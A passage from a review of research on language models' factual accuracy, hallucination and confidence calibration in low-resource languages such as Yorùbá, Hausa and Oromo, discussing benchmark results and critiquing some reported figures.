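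| Questions about | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| the UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| the US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In the English column, the models score about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on those about the UK or US, and unfamiliarity with English cannot be the reason. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers scores by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the UK and US. The UK and US rows never differ by much more than a point, although far more text online is about the US, so a country's prominence online does not explain the Nigerian gap by itself.

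Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates, since 30 points is more than three times 9. Measured in proportions, the knowledge effect is still larger, but the gap is much smaller. When the questions are asked in Yorùbá instead of English, the models lose 44% of their correct answers on Nigeria, 44% on the UK and 47% on the US. They seem to lose about the same fraction whatever the country, and the loss on Nigeria is small in points because they answered few of those questions correctly even in English. When the questions are in English but about Nigeria instead of the UK, the models give 59% fewer correct answers. A Yorùbá speaker who asks about Nigeria in Yorùbá is affected by both.

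Afolabi and colleagues also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. If the models knew the facts and merely struggled to write them in Yorùbá, accuracy should have recovered. It rose by only 1.9 points in Yorùbá and 0.5 in Pidgin, and fell by 0.9 in Hausa and 0.2 in Igbo. The models got about 13% right in this setup and 20% when the question was in English too, so the researchers go too far when they infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it. The 7-point gap must come from models misreading the question or failing to recall a fact they know. For example, all eight models knew in English that Nigeria's 2024 health survey interviewed women aged 15 to 49, but only four gave the right ages when asked in Yorùbá.

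### Strong models, weak models and one survey

The averages combine very different models. This table gives their accuracy on the Nigerian questions.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
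| Qwen3 (235B) | 18% | 16% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| N-ATLaS (8B) | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 (8B) | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

With 100 questions per cell, chance could easily produce differences of five points or more. The models differ more clearly on the UK and US questions, where they know more of the answers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored within about six points of their English accuracy when asked in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost 28 to 32 points, roughly two thirds of their correct answers. The strongest models can therefore use most of the facts they learned mainly from English when asked in languages with little text. This weakens the argument that a shortage of text in a language must make a model ignorant in it, but being able to use facts across languages does not help with facts that are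 scarce in all of them.

Adapting a model to Nigerian languages did not give it the missing facts. N-ATLaS's developers trained it on about 200,000 examples each of Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá. Their human raters preferred its Igbo to its Yorùbá, but its factual accuracy was lowest in Igbo.

The Nigerian questions cover a narrow range. The 2024 health survey supplies 81 of the 100 answers, and the models got only 8.6% of those right. They got 59.8% right on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for, and those eleven account for more than two fifths of all the correct answers on Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the survey's recent date does not explain the low accuracy, because accuracy on the 2006 census was similarly low, at 9.2%, but only three questions concern that census. Some UK and US answers may also be easier to guess, such as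 the share of people with basic sanitation in a rich country.

A larger test in English suggests that the problem extends beyond one survey. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 another 6,689 questions covering all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics, 96% of those on culture and 26% of those on statistics. The researchers attribute the low score on statistics to the fact that official figures are mostly in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose.

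### Why everyday culture gave the opposite result

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that language was the bigger obstacle. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs on everyday culture, each tied to a picture, in their own language and English. The researchers tested six open-weight models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions. The open-weight models did better in English, and some scored close to zero when they had to answer in an African language without multiple-choice options. To check whether language was the cause, the researchers added two tasks that need little cultural knowledge, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on general knowledge. Models also did much worse on these in African languages.

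Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subject matter. They argue that web text covers everyday culture fairly well, so a model has knowledge that it can fail to recall when the language changes. They also argue that web text covers official statistics so poorly that the model knows little about them to begin with, and changing the language can't lower its accuracy much.

The choice of models probably matters at least as much. The open-weight models in Afri-MCQA had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only large commercial model, did about equally well in English and the African languages. The Nigerian test shows the same split between strong and weak models. Afri-MCQA also has no matching questions about British or American life, so it cannot measure the knowledge effect on the same scale.

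Models also may not know everyday culture well. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much of its accuracy in English when the answer options were removed. The 96% on culture in the 54-country test covers prominent facts, which are easier to learn from the web than the everyday practices Tonja and colleagues asked about.

### Facts missing in both languages and facts within reach of one

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) applied the comparison to far more languages in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from school exams, professional certificates and licence tests, and used GPT-5.5 to translate each into English. A model can get a question right in both languages, only the original, only English, or neither.

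They call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group do no better than guessing in either language (at most 25% right with four options). Of the questions about fixed regional facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria, 25% for Ethiopia and 15% for Kenya. This agrees with the Nigerian test's finding that models lack some facts whatever the language. The ranking of countries is uncertain because exams differ in difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries with these questions.

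About half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria had accuracy significantly below 25%. Random guessing would average 25%, so the models must have tended to choose the same wrong options. They may have learned the same false claim, a wrong option may look more plausible than the right one, or the answer key may be wrong.

The next table covers all region-specific questions, including those about local rules. The last two columns give the share of questions that a model got right in one language but not the other.

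| Model | Accuracy, original language | Accuracy, English | Right only in original | Right only in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 69.2% | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 69.6% | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 64.9% | 61.1% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 53.6% | 56.6% | 12.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.9% | 43.9% | 13.0% | 24.0% |

All four commercial models did 4 to 10 points better in the original language. Eighteen of the twenty open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11 points. Translating questions into English first would therefore help users of most open-weight models but hurt users of the commercial ones.

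Part of the commercial models' advantage in the original language may come from faulty translation into English. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 81.1% in the original language and 75.5% in English even on questions that need no regional knowledge, such as mathematics and physics. There is no obvious reason for a model to understand physics better in other languages than in English, so the translations probably damaged some questions. But the gap was about twice as large on knowledge found mainly in local sources (75.2% against 63.3%), so translation errors are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

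For the weaker models, the losses look like general difficulty with the language. Of the region-specific questions that a model got right in English, it got between 9% and 58% wrong in the original language, depending on the model. This share was never more than 6 points lower on questions with no regional content. Larger open-weight models were more accurate overall, but Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between languages narrows with size.

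The size of the problem also varies greatly among languages with little text. The highest accuracy of any model was 27% on the Oromo exams, barely better than guessing, and over 90% on the Nepali exams. The exams are not equally hard, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Changing only the language of the evidence

A model that fails in Yorùbá may have misread the question or failed to recall the answer. The reading test by da Silva and Eicher removes the need for recall by giving the model an article that contains the answer. The article's language varies, but the question, the expected answer and the model's reply are always in English.

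Five models answered questions about 150 articles in 18 languages. The main score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how many words a reply shares with the expected answer. On questions that require inference or a grasp of the whole text, the average was 0.456 in English and 0.078 lower in the 16 target languages, a drop of about 17%. The average in Portuguese, a well-resourced language, was already 0.061 lower than in English. Most of the loss therefore comes from switching away from English, and the target languages score only about 0.016 below Portuguese on average.

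The gap tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources. Its correlation with the Joshi class was −0.594 across Portuguese and the 15 target languages that have a clear class, though Fon, a language of Benin, was the only one in class 0. When people compared two replies from the same model to the same question, they preferred the one based on the higher-resource language in 61.6% of 138 decisive judgments. This preference modestly supports the automatic scores, but the raters agreed little with one another when they scored replies individually.

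Two details suggest that the gap could be larger in ordinary use. The gap was 0.152 on questions that the articles' editors wrote for human readers, about twice the 0.078 on questions that a model generated. The articles also come from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish human translations in more than 1,000 languages. That range let the researchers include Fon and Aymara, but religious publications may make up a good part of the online text in such languages, so models may read these articles better than they would read a local newspaper.

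The 17% loss is smaller than the 44% loss between English and Yorùbá when models had to answer from memory. The comparison is rough because the models, languages and scores differ, but it suggests that models' trouble recalling facts adds to their trouble reading.

### Do errors scatter around an answer or miss it altogether?

Researchers have usually explained failures of recall by a knowledge barrier, meaning that a model that learned a fact from Hindi text cannot retrieve it when the question is in Hebrew. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model does retrieve the fact but is less certain of it, an explanation that predicts different errors.

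The researchers' example is Kreeda Bharti, which was founded in 1992 and has a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. A model facing a knowledge barrier would have to guess the year when asked in Hebrew, and its guesses could centre on any year, which would be a biased error. A model that is merely uncertain would give years scattered around its Hindi answer, and their average would still be close to 1992. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years.

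The argument can be stated more exactly. A model assigns every possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the change of language only adds uncertainty, it shrinks all the scores by a common factor γ between 0 and 1. The order of the answers stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together. Let p be the probability of the top answer in the source language and m the number of possible answers. The probability q of the same answer in the other language then satisfies

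q ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − p) / p)^γ)

The two sides are equal when all the other answers are equally likely. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and γ is one half. If the model gives its top answer 99% of the time in Hindi, it gives the same answer 50% of the time in Hebrew. If the Hindi rate is 90%, the Hebrew rate is 23%. So the model can answer wrongly most of the time even though the right answer is still its most likely one.

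Asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish the two explanations, because averaging the replies, or taking the most common one, cancels out scatter but not bias. Piratla and colleagues drew ten replies per question from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One test used facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in a single language, and the other mixed languages within multiple-choice questions. The more replies they combined, the more closely the answers in the two languages agreed. They estimate that 90% to 95% of questions fit the scatter explanation.

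Names seem to cause much of the uncertainty. Leaving names in the spelling of the source language removed 60% to 70% of the gap in the older Gemini 2.0 models. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt also raised the share of cases that GPT-5 got right in both the source language and the other language, from 50.9% to 54.8%. DeepSeek-R1's share rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. However, the translations came with the test, and an ordinary user would not have them.

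The data therefore favour scatter over a barrier, but this evidence has limits that matter for low-resource languages. The replies scatter around the model's answer in the source language, which may itself be wrong. A question that the model cannot answer in either language may also count as scatter if the two sets of guesses have similar averages. Piratla and colleagues restrict their conclusion to languages that are well represented in training. The Nigerian test used one reply per question, so it cannot be used to extend that conclusion to Yorùbá.

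Repeating a question would not expose models' errors on the dark exam questions from Ghana and Nigeria. Where models score below chance in both languages, they favour a wrong answer in both, and would tend to give it again if asked again. Removing randomness from a model's replies can also hide its uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 1986 for Kreeda Bharti every time when the sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, was zero.

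### Refusals, vague answers and replies in the wrong language

Most of these tests measure accuracy rather than hallucination. The NaijaFacts prompt asks for only the answer, and the judge marks a refusal as wrong, so a model that scores 11% might have given false answers to the other 89% of questions or declined to answer them. The prompt also discourages models from declining or adding a caution, so the test cannot show how often they would abstain if free to do so. Romanou and colleagues require a letter from A to D, so a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess.

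Two smaller studies examine more closely what models say when they fail. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked four models 99 questions about mpox in Burmese. They used a classifier to judge whether each reply agreed with the reference answer, contradicted it or did neither, and counted contradictions as hallucinations. With a plain prompt, the hallucination rate per answer was 19% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 11% for Gemini 2.5, 8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 5% for SeaLLM, a small regional model.

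SeaLLM's low rate is misleading. Between 40% and 50% of its replies were generic, and a vague reply seldom contradicts anything. One reply in the study listed "diseases, symptoms, and other disease contacts" as the people most at risk. A measure that counts only contradictions scores this nonsense better than a specific answer with one mistake. Some errors were specific and dangerous, such as the claim that children cannot catch mpox.

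For Armenian, Trivedi and colleagues used 50 general questions. Removing the passage that contained the answer raised the hallucination rate from 30% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 and from 24% to 56% for HyGPT, an Armenian model. The classifier was unreliable here. It labelled 17 of Gemini's replies as contradictions that people judged true, although a rate of 30% implies only 15 contradictions. The researchers did not ask the models either set of questions in English, so the study cannot measure a language effect.

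Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, compare languages using 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. They tested 14 open-weight models and counted replies in the wrong language separately from factual errors. When the instructions were in English, 22% to 47% of replies were in the wrong language, depending on the model, and usually in English. They call this "language hallucination", although such a reply may be true.

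Marking a correct answer in the wrong language as a factual error makes models look less knowledgeable than they are. The average score across models and tasks was 0.23 out of 1 under strict marking. It rose to 0.385 when the researchers compared each reply with the answer in the language the model had used and accepted close spellings. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the rise came from accepting other languages. Giving the instructions in the language of the question made most models more likely to reply in that language, but it also lowered their scores. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, wrong-language replies fell from 29% to 22% and the strict score from 0.42 to 0.35.

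Models scored highest in English overall, and the mTREx study also found lower accuracy in Bengali and Urdu. The Indian comparison is less exact than the Nigerian one because Gemini 2.5 Pro translated most of the questions and people checked only about a tenth of them.

One part of the Indian test comes close to measuring whether a model declines when it should, using questions with no valid answer. One example is who the prime minister of Gujarat is, when the state has a chief minister instead. The model should reply that the question is invalid. The average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages, which suggests that models are more likely to accept a false premise in those languages. However, the scoring is based on a set reply, so a model that explained the mistake in its own words could lose marks. In Odia, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.27 when the instructions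 were also in Odia.

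## Calibration of the models' internal probabilities

Lower accuracy in a language does less harm if the model's confidence drops too. Researchers can check whether it does in open models, where they can see the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. They usually summarise the result with the expected calibration error (ECE), which can rise only because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. It can also rise while accuracy stays constant, because the model's confidence has become less reliable.

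### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Calibration makes some hallucination unavoidable in a model that has only been pretrained. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made this argument for plain statements of fact. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know".

Their theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let s be the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

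error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. Facts that occur once matter because their share is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that the training text never mentions, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound is also nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a way to build a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate exceeds s by at most a term that vanishes as N grows.

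Calibration has a narrower meaning here than in the ECE. It is measured by δ, which considers all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text. Training keeps δ small, because if the model gave these statements too much probability as a group, scaling down their probabilities would improve its fit to the text. A model can avoid the bound only by giving up calibration. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its output is nothing like the training text.

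Applying the theorem to low-resource languages is an inference, and a weak one when there are few training examples. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the lower bound is about 19% with a billion training examples and 8% with a million. With ten thousand, it is below zero and guarantees nothing. A language with little text probably has a larger share of facts that occur only once, which raises the bound, but it also has fewer examples, which lowers it. The proof also does not cover facts that a model carries over from another language.

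Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". To stop tests from rewarding guesses, they propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and a refusal earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The scheme rewards abstention only in a model that can judge its own chances. A model that is 80% confident but right 35% of the time would answer every question and lose an average of 1.6 points on each.

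### First signs of worse calibration outside English

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples and tested them in other languages. These models classify text instead of writing it. When XLM-R had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3 percentage points in English, 13.3 on average in 14 other languages and 19.1 in Swahili. ECE was higher in languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.80), but also in languages whose grammar is less similar to that of English (−0.88), so these correlations don't show which of the two matters.

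A correction called temperature scaling removed much of the calibration error. It divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant, which researchers choose using questions with known answers. A constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence on every question but leaves its preferred answer unchanged. With a constant chosen on English examples alone, XLM-R's average ECE in the other languages fell from 13.3 to 6.7, while its accuracy stayed at 74.9%. Low accuracy therefore cannot have been the only reason for the higher ECE.

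Yang, Dan and colleagues found the same pattern in five models that answer questions about a passage (*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, 2023). Outside English, the share of wrong answers was 70% higher and the ECE 145% higher. In points, accuracy was 23 lower and the ECE 11 higher. The relative increase in ECE was larger only because the English ECE was small. If the models were already overconfident in English, their confidence must also have been lower in the other languages, by about half as much as their accuracy.

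### Eight models and more than 100 languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Beyond the Final Layer*, testing eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two human-translated multiple-choice tests. MMMLU covers school and professional knowledge in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading in 122 language variants. Each question came with eight solved examples in the same language, and a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option.

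The table gives their MMMLU results for six of the models. The low-resource group consists of Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yorùbá, and the high-resource group includes English. Each cell gives the low-resource average, then the high-resource average. ECE and Brier scores are in points.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 36% / 47% | 23.0 / 21.7 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
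| Aya | 38% / 52% | 29.6 / 24.3 | 32.8 / 30.8 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 35% / 55% | 27.1 / 16.7 | 30.0 / 22.2 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Phi | 30% / 56% | 30.0 / 24.3 | 25.3 / 21.4 | 0.51 / 0.63 |
| Mistral | 15% / 34% | 38.8 / 30.1 | 18.1 / 25.0 | 0.62 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 18% / 36% | 36.6 / 17.4 | 15.8 / 22.8 | 0.57 / 0.58 |

All six models have a higher ECE in the low-resource group. The grouping is rough, since it counts Arabic and Hindi as low-resource although both rank high in the Joshi classes. For LLaMA3, the main gap is between English and all the other languages. Its ECE is 4.6 in English, and without English its high-resource average would be 23.8, slightly worse than its low-resource average.

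### Checking the Brier scores against the ECE

Mistral and DeepSeek have a worse ECE but a better (lower) Brier score in the low-resource group. The reported Brier scores fit the usual formula, which penalizes wrong answers only slightly when confidence is low. A model that is always wrong with 20% confidence scores 4 points. DeepSeek got 2.8% of the Yorùbá questions right and scored 4.9. Random guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the model was probably not choosing one of the letters.

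Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation for LLaMA3 in Chinese, where accuracy was 23%, and advise against interpreting calibration in languages where a model does no better than chance. This accounts for the good Brier scores, but some of the reported ECE values are inconsistent with those scores. The ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, because averaging within a group of answers cannot increase the distance between confidence and outcome. Mistral's Brier score in Hindi is 0.062, so its ECE can be at most 0.25, but the reported value is 0.40. Ten results for Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi exceed this limit, all in languages where the model's accuracy was below 14%.

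Other ECE values are too low, because ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. Aya's average confidence on MMMLU was 77% and its accuracy was less than 49%, so its ECE must be at least 28 points, but the reported averages are between 24 and 27. Weighting every confidence group equally, regardless of how many answers it contains, could produce both kinds of discrepancy. Whatever the cause, the MMMLU figures for ECE are less reliable than those for AUROC and average confidence.

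AUROC worsened more consistently than ECE outside English. All eight models were worse at ranking their answers, with AUROC 6 to 16 points lower, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. The difference in ECE was statistically clear in only five, and Olmo3 had a slightly higher ECE in English.

LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly. Its accuracy fell from 61% in English to an average of 41% in the other languages, and its average confidence fell further, from 59% to 34%. In English it was 24 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but in the other languages the difference was only 6 points.

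The reading test extends this to languages with far less text. These are some of LLaMA3's results:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| Swahili | 67% | 8.1 | 0.75 |
| Japanese | 67% | 29.9 | 0.73 |
| Lao | 33% | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| Oromo | 32% | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| Burmese | 1% | 72.5 | 0.07 |

Lao and Oromo have a lower ECE than English. The model answers about a third of the questions correctly in both languages, and its confidence is about the same, so it is well calibrated. However, its AUROC for Oromo is close to chance. A user could learn from these probabilities that the model is bad at Oromo, but not which answers to reject. Japanese, which has far more text than either language, has one of the highest ECEs on the test.

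Across all the languages, those with a larger share of web text tended to have lower (better) Brier scores (rank correlation −0.59) and higher AUROC (0.66). The Brier score depends on accuracy, so its correlation partly reflects that models answer more questions correctly in languages with more text. The AUROC correlation is better evidence that less text makes confidence less informative.

### When confidence does not move at all

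Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of research because the options are fixed, but people mostly ask models for written answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore also had LLaMA3 solve maths problems step by step in eight languages and answer open factual questions in seven. One of their confidence measures was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table shows this sum for some of the languages.

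| Language | Maths: accuracy | ECE | Sum | Open questions: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 19 | 85 | 52% | 14 | 66 |
| Spanish | 56% | 28 | 84 | 43% | 25 | 68 |
| Russian | 47% | 38 | 85 | 26% | 40 | 66 |
| Japanese | 44% | 40 | 84 | 18% | 45 | 64 |
| Thai | 36% | 48 | 85 | 24% | 45 | 69 |
| Bengali | 14% | 73 | 87 | – | – | – |

The sums hardly vary, even in the languages left out of the table. LLaMA3 seems to have been about 85% confident in its maths whether it got two thirds of the problems right or one in seven. The higher ECE outside English therefore reflects only lower accuracy, and users can't tell from the model's confidence that its answers are less reliable in Bengali.

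The contrast with the multiple-choice results probably comes from how confidence was measured. Most tokens in a worked solution are routine words and figures that are easy to predict from the preceding text, so a model can assign high probability to a solution whose answer is wrong. In the multiple-choice tests, confidence is the probability of the option letter alone.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

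Zhou and colleagues trace the poor calibration on multiple-choice questions to the model's last layers. A language model passes text through a series of layers, 32 in LLaMA3, and converts the output of the last one into probabilities. They applied the same conversion to every layer's output and recorded how much probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 in Aya, and then got worse.

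They suggest that the earlier layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that the last layers adapt it to English output because the training was mostly on English. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training.

Part of the pattern could arise without any such specialisation. A model's confidence in its final answer is usually low in the early layers and rises in later ones. If it ends far above the model's accuracy, it will normally match that accuracy somewhere in between, and a layer near that point will have a low ECE even if it contains no better information. In a sample of Bengali maths problems where LLaMA3 got 18% right, one measure of confidence had an ECE of 66 points at the last layer and 1.6 at layer 23.

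AUROC is a better check because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Using the best single layer instead of the final one raised AUROC on MMMLU from 0.64 to 0.71 in LLaMA3 and from 0.65 to 0.85 in a 70-billion-parameter version. In Aya it fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. So the earlier layers of the LLaMA models contain a better signal, but in Aya they mainly lower confidence to a more suitable level.

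Building on this finding, a method called LACE uses labelled questions in each language to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, then averages their probabilities. On MMMLU this reduced the average ECE from 22.4 to 6.0 in LLaMA3 and from 24.4 to 11.4 in Aya. An additional correction lowered both to between 3 and 4. The comparison with the corrected last layer favours LACE, however, because LACE's additional correction was fitted to each language, while the last layer's corrections used one setting for all languages.

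The gains were smaller on open questions, where LACE lowered the average ECE outside English from 25.7 to 21.1 but raised it in English from 15.5 to 18.2. LACE requires about 500 labelled questions per language to choose layers reliably, and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants do not have.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Comparisons between languages mix changes in accuracy with changes in confidence. A cleaner test compares a model with itself in the same language, before and after additional training. Huang, Lu and colleagues made this comparison for three small open models in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026). They first measured the accuracy and confidence of versions that had completed only the first training stage, using two multiple-choice tests, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and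 MMLU-ProX in 29. They then trained the models to follow requests (instruction tuning) on examples in high-resource languages and repeated the tests.

These are averages over all 42 languages of GlobalMMLU for two of the three collections, OpenHermes and Tulu 3. The last column shows results after tuning with label smoothing, a method for limiting overconfidence.

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with smoothing |
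|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

In every row, accuracy rose slightly while calibration got worse. Since accuracy did not fall, the higher expected calibration error (ECE) must come from added confidence. In the most extreme case, Gemma's accuracy rose by 5 points and its ECE by 27.

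The same happened in low-resource languages that the tuning data did not include. In Yorùbá, accuracy stayed the same and confidence rose. In Amharic, one round of tuning made Gemma and Mistral more confident, though their answers were still close to random guesses. Gemma's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 28.7% and its ECE from 7.1 to 13.8, while Mistral's accuracy fell from 25.6% to 24.9% and its ECE rose from 7.2 to 14.4.

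OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show a similar loss of calibration. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which earlier theoretical work links to poor calibration, but they did not measure this.

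Tuning does not always worsen calibration. On MMLU-ProX, which offers up to ten options per question, Mistral's ECE fell from 15.0 to about 13 after tuning with either collection, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.5% or 31.2%, depending on the collection. The averages do not show whether tuning harms calibration more in low-resource languages than in others, since calibration on GlobalMMLU worsened in all the languages.

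### How label smoothing limits the damage

In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the right option and 0 for all others. A model that already gives the right option 95% can still come closer to the target by raising it to 99%, and training keeps pushing it in that direction. Label smoothing sets a less extreme target. With K options and a smoothing rate β, it is

right option: (1 − β) + β/K

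each wrong option: β/K

With four options and a label smoothing rate of 0.1, the target probability is 0.925 for the right option and 0.025 for each of the others. Training therefore penalizes the model for giving the right option a probability above 0.925. During instruction tuning, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the target for the right token is just above 0.9.

Huang and colleagues applied smoothing only to the tuning data, so the method needs no text in the low-resource languages. It brought the ECE on GlobalMMLU close to its original level for both collections in the table and changed accuracy by at most half a point. It probably carries over between languages because it discourages extreme probabilities whatever the language.

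Smoothing helped much less with Alpaca, the third collection. It lowered the ECE from 24.2 to 17.0 in Gemma, from 19.2 to 15.9 in Mistral and from 16.2 to 13.1 in Llama, but these values were still far above those before tuning. In Amharic, a smoothing rate of 0.1 lowered Gemma's ECE only from 13.8 to 12.0, while a rate of 0.2 lowered it to 9.3. However, stronger smoothing can also reduce accuracy.

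### Thresholds set in English

Some software acts on a model's probabilities without showing them to anyone. A filter may block a request if the model assigns a probability above 90% that it is harmful, or pass a question to a person when the model's confidence is low. Developers do this with decision models, which are language models tuned to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options.

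Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 of the highest-ranked open decision models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, in 14 languages. The tasks included factual knowledge, reading, detecting what a user wants and recognising toxic text. They compared each language with English using items that exist in both. The first three columns of figures give the average change from English, in points. The fourth gives the accuracy of the answers a model accepts at a threshold chosen to give 95% accuracy in English.

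| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy at the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

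Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English, and on average confidence fell by about half as much as accuracy. The models were only 0.4 points overconfident in English, so their overconfidence in the other languages was not simply carried over from English. The practical effect is clearest in Tamil, where the English confidence threshold lets through 10% errors instead of 5%.

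In reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. In knowledge tasks, which are most relevant to hallucination, accuracy fell by 6.5 points but confidence fell by only 3.3. The largest mismatch was in Swahili safety tasks, where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points.

Calibration does not depend on exactly the same factors as accuracy. Language and base model together explain 94% of the variation in accuracy loss, but only 62% of the variation in the growth of overconfidence. Models with the same base that were tuned by different developers lost similar amounts of accuracy but differed more in how well their confidence adjusted to the loss. Some of the miscalibration must therefore come from tuning. This is consistent with other evidence that language predicts calibration even after controlling for accuracy.

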